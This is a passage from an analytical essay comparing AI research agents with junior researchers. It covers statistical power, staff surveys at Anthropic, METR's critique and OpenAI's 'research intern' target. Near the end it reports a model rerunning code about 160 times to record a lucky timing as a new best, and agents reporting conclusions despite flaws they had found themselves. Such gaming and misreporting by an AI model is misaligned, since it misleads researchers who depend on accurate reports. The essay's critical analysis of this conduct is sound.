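An agent that can never succeed is certain to fail both times, while an agent as good as the researchers has an 81% chance of failing both times. Two failures therefore multiply the odds that an agent can never succeed, rather than being as good as the researchers, by only 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2. If good researchers succeed 30% of the time, an equally good agent has a 49% chance of failing twice, so two failures roughly double the odds.

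The two rejections in the shadow evaluations are somewhat stronger evidence than this. An agent with six days can try several ideas, so a rejected paper represents more than one failure. If each of the TabPFN agent's six approaches had an independent 10% chance of success, all six would fail 53% of the time. Human researchers had also found enough on both questions to write a paper, so these questions were more promising than an average new idea. Even so, two rejections alone could not show that agents choose worse than people.

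A study that compares success rates needs many more ideas. Kohavi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number in each group,

n = 16σ² ÷ δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of a single result. The rule assumes the usual two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For success rates of 10% and 30%, the variance at the average rate of 20% is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so n is 16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04 = 64. The 16 is rounded up, and a more exact formula is

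n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. This gives 62 ideas per group. At 103 hours each, carrying out all 124 would take one person more than six years of full-time work. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Telling 10% from 4%, the rough upper estimates for the human and AI projects, would take about 280 ideas per group.

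A study that grades projects on a scale can need fewer of them than one that counts successes. Si and colleagues could show with 43 projects that scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ones, because they compared each idea's scores before and after execution. That comparison removed much of the variation between good and bad ideas.

### Dropping ideas after weak tests

People who think agents have poor taste can accept all this and still point to how the agents in the shadow evaluations tested their hypotheses, because an agent decides how to test an idea even if the idea fails through bad luck. The experts had criticised the testing, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the final papers presented "underpowered negative results as substantive findings".

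A low base rate does not excuse a weak test. Suppose again that 10% of ideas work, and for simplicity that a useless idea never passes. If an idea fails a test with power w, the chance that it works after all is

0.1(1 − w) ÷ [0.1(1 − w) + 0.9].

An idea that fails a test with 80% power has about a 2% chance of working. If the test had 30% power, the chance is still about 7%, so the researcher has learned very little. If six ideas all fail tests this weak, the chance that at least one of them works is 36%, compared with 12% after the stronger tests. These numbers are only illustrative, and Nguyen doubted the signals that the TabPFN agent tried.

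A low success rate also makes it harder to defend stopping early. The TabPFN agent stopped after six attempts. If each idea independently has a one in ten chance of succeeding, six attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success, and twenty give 88%.

Human researchers run weak tests too. Kohavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the median statistical power of neuroscience studies is about 21%. Showing that agents test ideas worse than people do would therefore require a base rate for people's bad tests, as well as one for their bad ideas. TasteVal offers a small comparison, in which the strongest experts allowed for random variation more carefully than Fable 5.1 did, though ordinary researchers may be less careful. But the agents in the shadow evaluations had the money and time for larger tests, and the failure rate of good ideas doesn't explain why they didn't run them.

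## How agents compare with junior researchers

Like agents, new doctoral students may give up on a good idea after too small a test, so supervisors often choose a student's first problem themselves. If agents can also carry out research but not yet choose it well, the gap is real but not unique to AI. Comparing agents with senior researchers would then exaggerate the gap.

Giving junior researchers the same tests as agents would show how much of the gap is peculiar to AI. It would also remove any measurement error that affects both. Let Eₐ and Dₐ be the agent's standing in execution and direction choice, and Eⱼ and Dⱼ the juniors' standing. If the errors e and d are the same for both, the difference between the two measured gaps is

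[(Eₐ + e) − (Dₐ + d)] − [(Eⱼ + e) − (Dⱼ + d)] = (Eₐ − Dₐ) − (Eⱼ − Dⱼ).

For example, junior researchers might outperform 40% of experts at execution and 15% at choosing directions, while an agent outperforms 60% and 15%. The agent's gap would be 45 points and the juniors' gap 25, which leaves 20 points specific to the agent. Strict graders would not change that figure if they marked juniors and the agent down equally. Contamination and poor scaffolds would still change it, because they affect only the agent.

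Nobody seems to have made this comparison for a whole research project.

### Learning to choose, or being chosen

Anthropic describes its employees as moving from set tasks to choosing problems, but this is one company's account of how it assigns work. It fits the idea that judgement grows with practice, but companies also promote people who already have good judgement, and that selection alone can look like growth. Suppose 20 of 100 new researchers have good judgement and nobody's judgement changes. If the company promotes 80% of those 20 and 10% of the others, it promotes 16 people with good judgement and 8 without. Two-thirds of its senior staff then have good judgement, compared with a fifth of its new staff.

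Senior researchers probably learned some of their taste by seeing how their choices turned out, and had some of it from the start. If people learn taste this way, agents might too, and perhaps sooner, since an agent can finish a project in days. But if senior researchers mostly had good taste from the start, the resemblance between agents and new staff is weak evidence about how agents will develop.

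### Comparisons with people

The system card for Mythos Preview compares the model with a wide range of people on one short task that applies machine learning to biology. The task was to use a few measurements of how RNA sequences relate to their function to predict the function of other sequences and design new ones that work as well as possible. The people came from the top of the US job market in this field and were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use.

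Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts beat at least three-quarters of the people at both prediction and design, but did not beat the best person at either. This doesn't seem like junior-level work, although people set the goal and the model only had to choose an approach. Anthropic says the implications for longer tasks are unclear.

In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished project. This test is closer to open research, but nobody measured how well people would do at finding the same insights. The estimate of several days to a week came from people working on a simplified version of the task, and it is for an experienced engineer, not a novice. The researchers who developed the task considered some of the model's discoveries genuine insights that require an understanding of algorithms.

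Opus 4.6 had found only two of the five. This comparison covers one task, so the apparently fast improvement could be luck. If two equally good models each had five insights to find and found six in total, a given one of them would find four or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The project also gave clear and fairly fast feedback, so it may have been unusually easy to automate. A student might also judge ideas poorly and test hypotheses weakly, but without students' results we can't tell whether their judgement was better or worse than the model's.

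Two benchmarks described earlier suggest that agents don't match any single stage of a human research career. The researchers who outscored every model on TASTE included some fairly junior ones, yet the best models beat experienced researchers on TasteVal. If both results hold, agents are worse than some junior researchers at judging proposals and better than experienced ones at choosing the next experiment, though the shortfall on TASTE is uncertain.

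### Asking staff about a replacement

In early 2026, Anthropic asked members of its technical staff whether each of two models could replace an entry-level researcher, either now or after three months of work on its scaffold. These were their initial answers:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Likely, or an even chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |

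Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the higher answers for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said they had either used an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement within three months. It did not follow up on the Mythos Preview survey, but suspected that doing so would lower the numbers.

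METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the Opus 4.6 survey. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought replacement impossible and someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer. The main question also appeared under a heading about abilities Anthropic did not expect to see within three months, which may have encouraged low answers.

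Because Anthropic questioned only the people with high answers, its follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and in the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

Colleagues may also influence each other. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional or social pressure.

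METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that perceived and actual gains differ.

Anthropic said the Mythos Preview answers were consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz replied that the answers don't rule out that it is one. The two surveys together support that objection. Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model, yet about the same share of staff saw it as a replacement now or within three months (28%, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6). Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 respondents at random, the 95% confidence interval for the 28% would run from about 10% to 53%. Surveys this small can't show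 whether models are getting closer to a junior researcher's level.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR based this conclusion on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report of such automation after months of public use.

The staff's comments are more useful than the counts. Some thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and said that, with some help, it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. But they said it lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. The main weaknesses listed for Mythos Preview relative to an entry-level researcher again included taste, along with managing ambiguous week-long tasks and checking its own work.

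If the staff are right, a gap remains even when agents are compared with junior researchers, because new researchers at Anthropic have some taste that these models lacked. But people who get such jobs are probably better than the average doctoral student. Anthropic has also released stronger models since then.

### What OpenAI meant by an intern

OpenAI defined a public target by comparison with junior staff. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute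 Push*.

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, its definition of an intern covered only well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet this definition without any research taste. A human intern also starts with tasks that someone else has defined, but the supervisor usually hopes to learn whether the intern has ideas worth following.

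OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Four agents running at once can add half an agent-workday in an hour, even if none of their work is useful.

After Claude had spent one to two days on a piece of work with little help, an Anthropic employee said they would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had returned with the same results in that time. Anthropic published the remark, which is one person's impression of a single piece of work.

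### Where the likeness fails

Agents know far more of the literature than a new student and work much faster. A student may choose a bad idea because they don't know that others have tried it, or stick with one because they have no time to start again. Neither reason applies to the agents in the shadow evaluations, which had read the literature and stopped looking for new approaches with days left.

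Some of the models' mistakes also seem unlike a student's. Anthropic says its models, including Mythos Preview, make strange choices that a human researcher or engineer would not. In one case, after the model had finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to try for a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

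That time was about two standard deviations faster than usual. If timings follow a bell curve, about 1 run in 44 would be at least that fast by chance, so 100 runs have about a 90% chance of including one. A student might keep a lucky result, but would probably not run a program a hundred times to get one while recording that as the purpose.

In another case, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. Mythos Preview confidently gave two contradictory answers. It sent a test message only when the user asked it to, and the test showed that the second answer was wrong. This was the most informative experiment, and it took almost no effort. Plenty of new engineers have also neglected to run such an easy test, so this case supports the comparison better than the repeated timings do.

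A supervisor expects feedback to gradually correct a student's bad habits. Several full-time Anthropic employees worked on similar problems in AI agents for months, and the company did not believe that more persistent feedback or better elicitation would generally solve them.

Students also take lessons from one project to the next. A model's weights normally stay the same while it works, so an agent can carry over only what its notes and history contain. Such records gave agents a head start in experiments by Qin and colleagues and improved models' predictions in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. But neither study tested whether an agent chooses better research questions after several open-ended projects.

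Agents improve mostly when a company trains a new model. Every copy of that model has the improvement immediately, whereas each student has to learn separately. A company's agents might therefore improve from year to year even if no agent learned from its own projects.

### A label or a cause

Comparing agents with junior researchers explains the gap only if it has the same cause in both. The most plausible shared cause is inexperience. Neither a new student nor a model that has learned mainly from published work has seen many research choices go wrong. Inexperience would explain why records of earlier experiments help models predict results.

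Inexperience is a worse explanation when agents identify a critical flaw in their own work but report the same conclusion anyway, as happened in most of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined. It doesn't explain why the best models beat experienced people on TasteVal. "Junior researcher" therefore mostly describes the work people give to agents. The term may even overstate the judgement of models from early 2026, if Anthropic's staff were right that those models had less taste than a new colleague.

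A better test would give agents and new doctoral students the same series of open-ended projects, with a supervisor's comments after each. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes randomised comparisons between people and AI, among other measures, but says they take much more effort than staff surveys. METR (2026) has already tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task that may be suitable, called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

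If inexperience causes the gap, both the students and the agents should get better at choosing research as the projects go on, provided the agents can keep their notes. If only the students improve, the two groups may have started out with similar weaknesses for different reasons.
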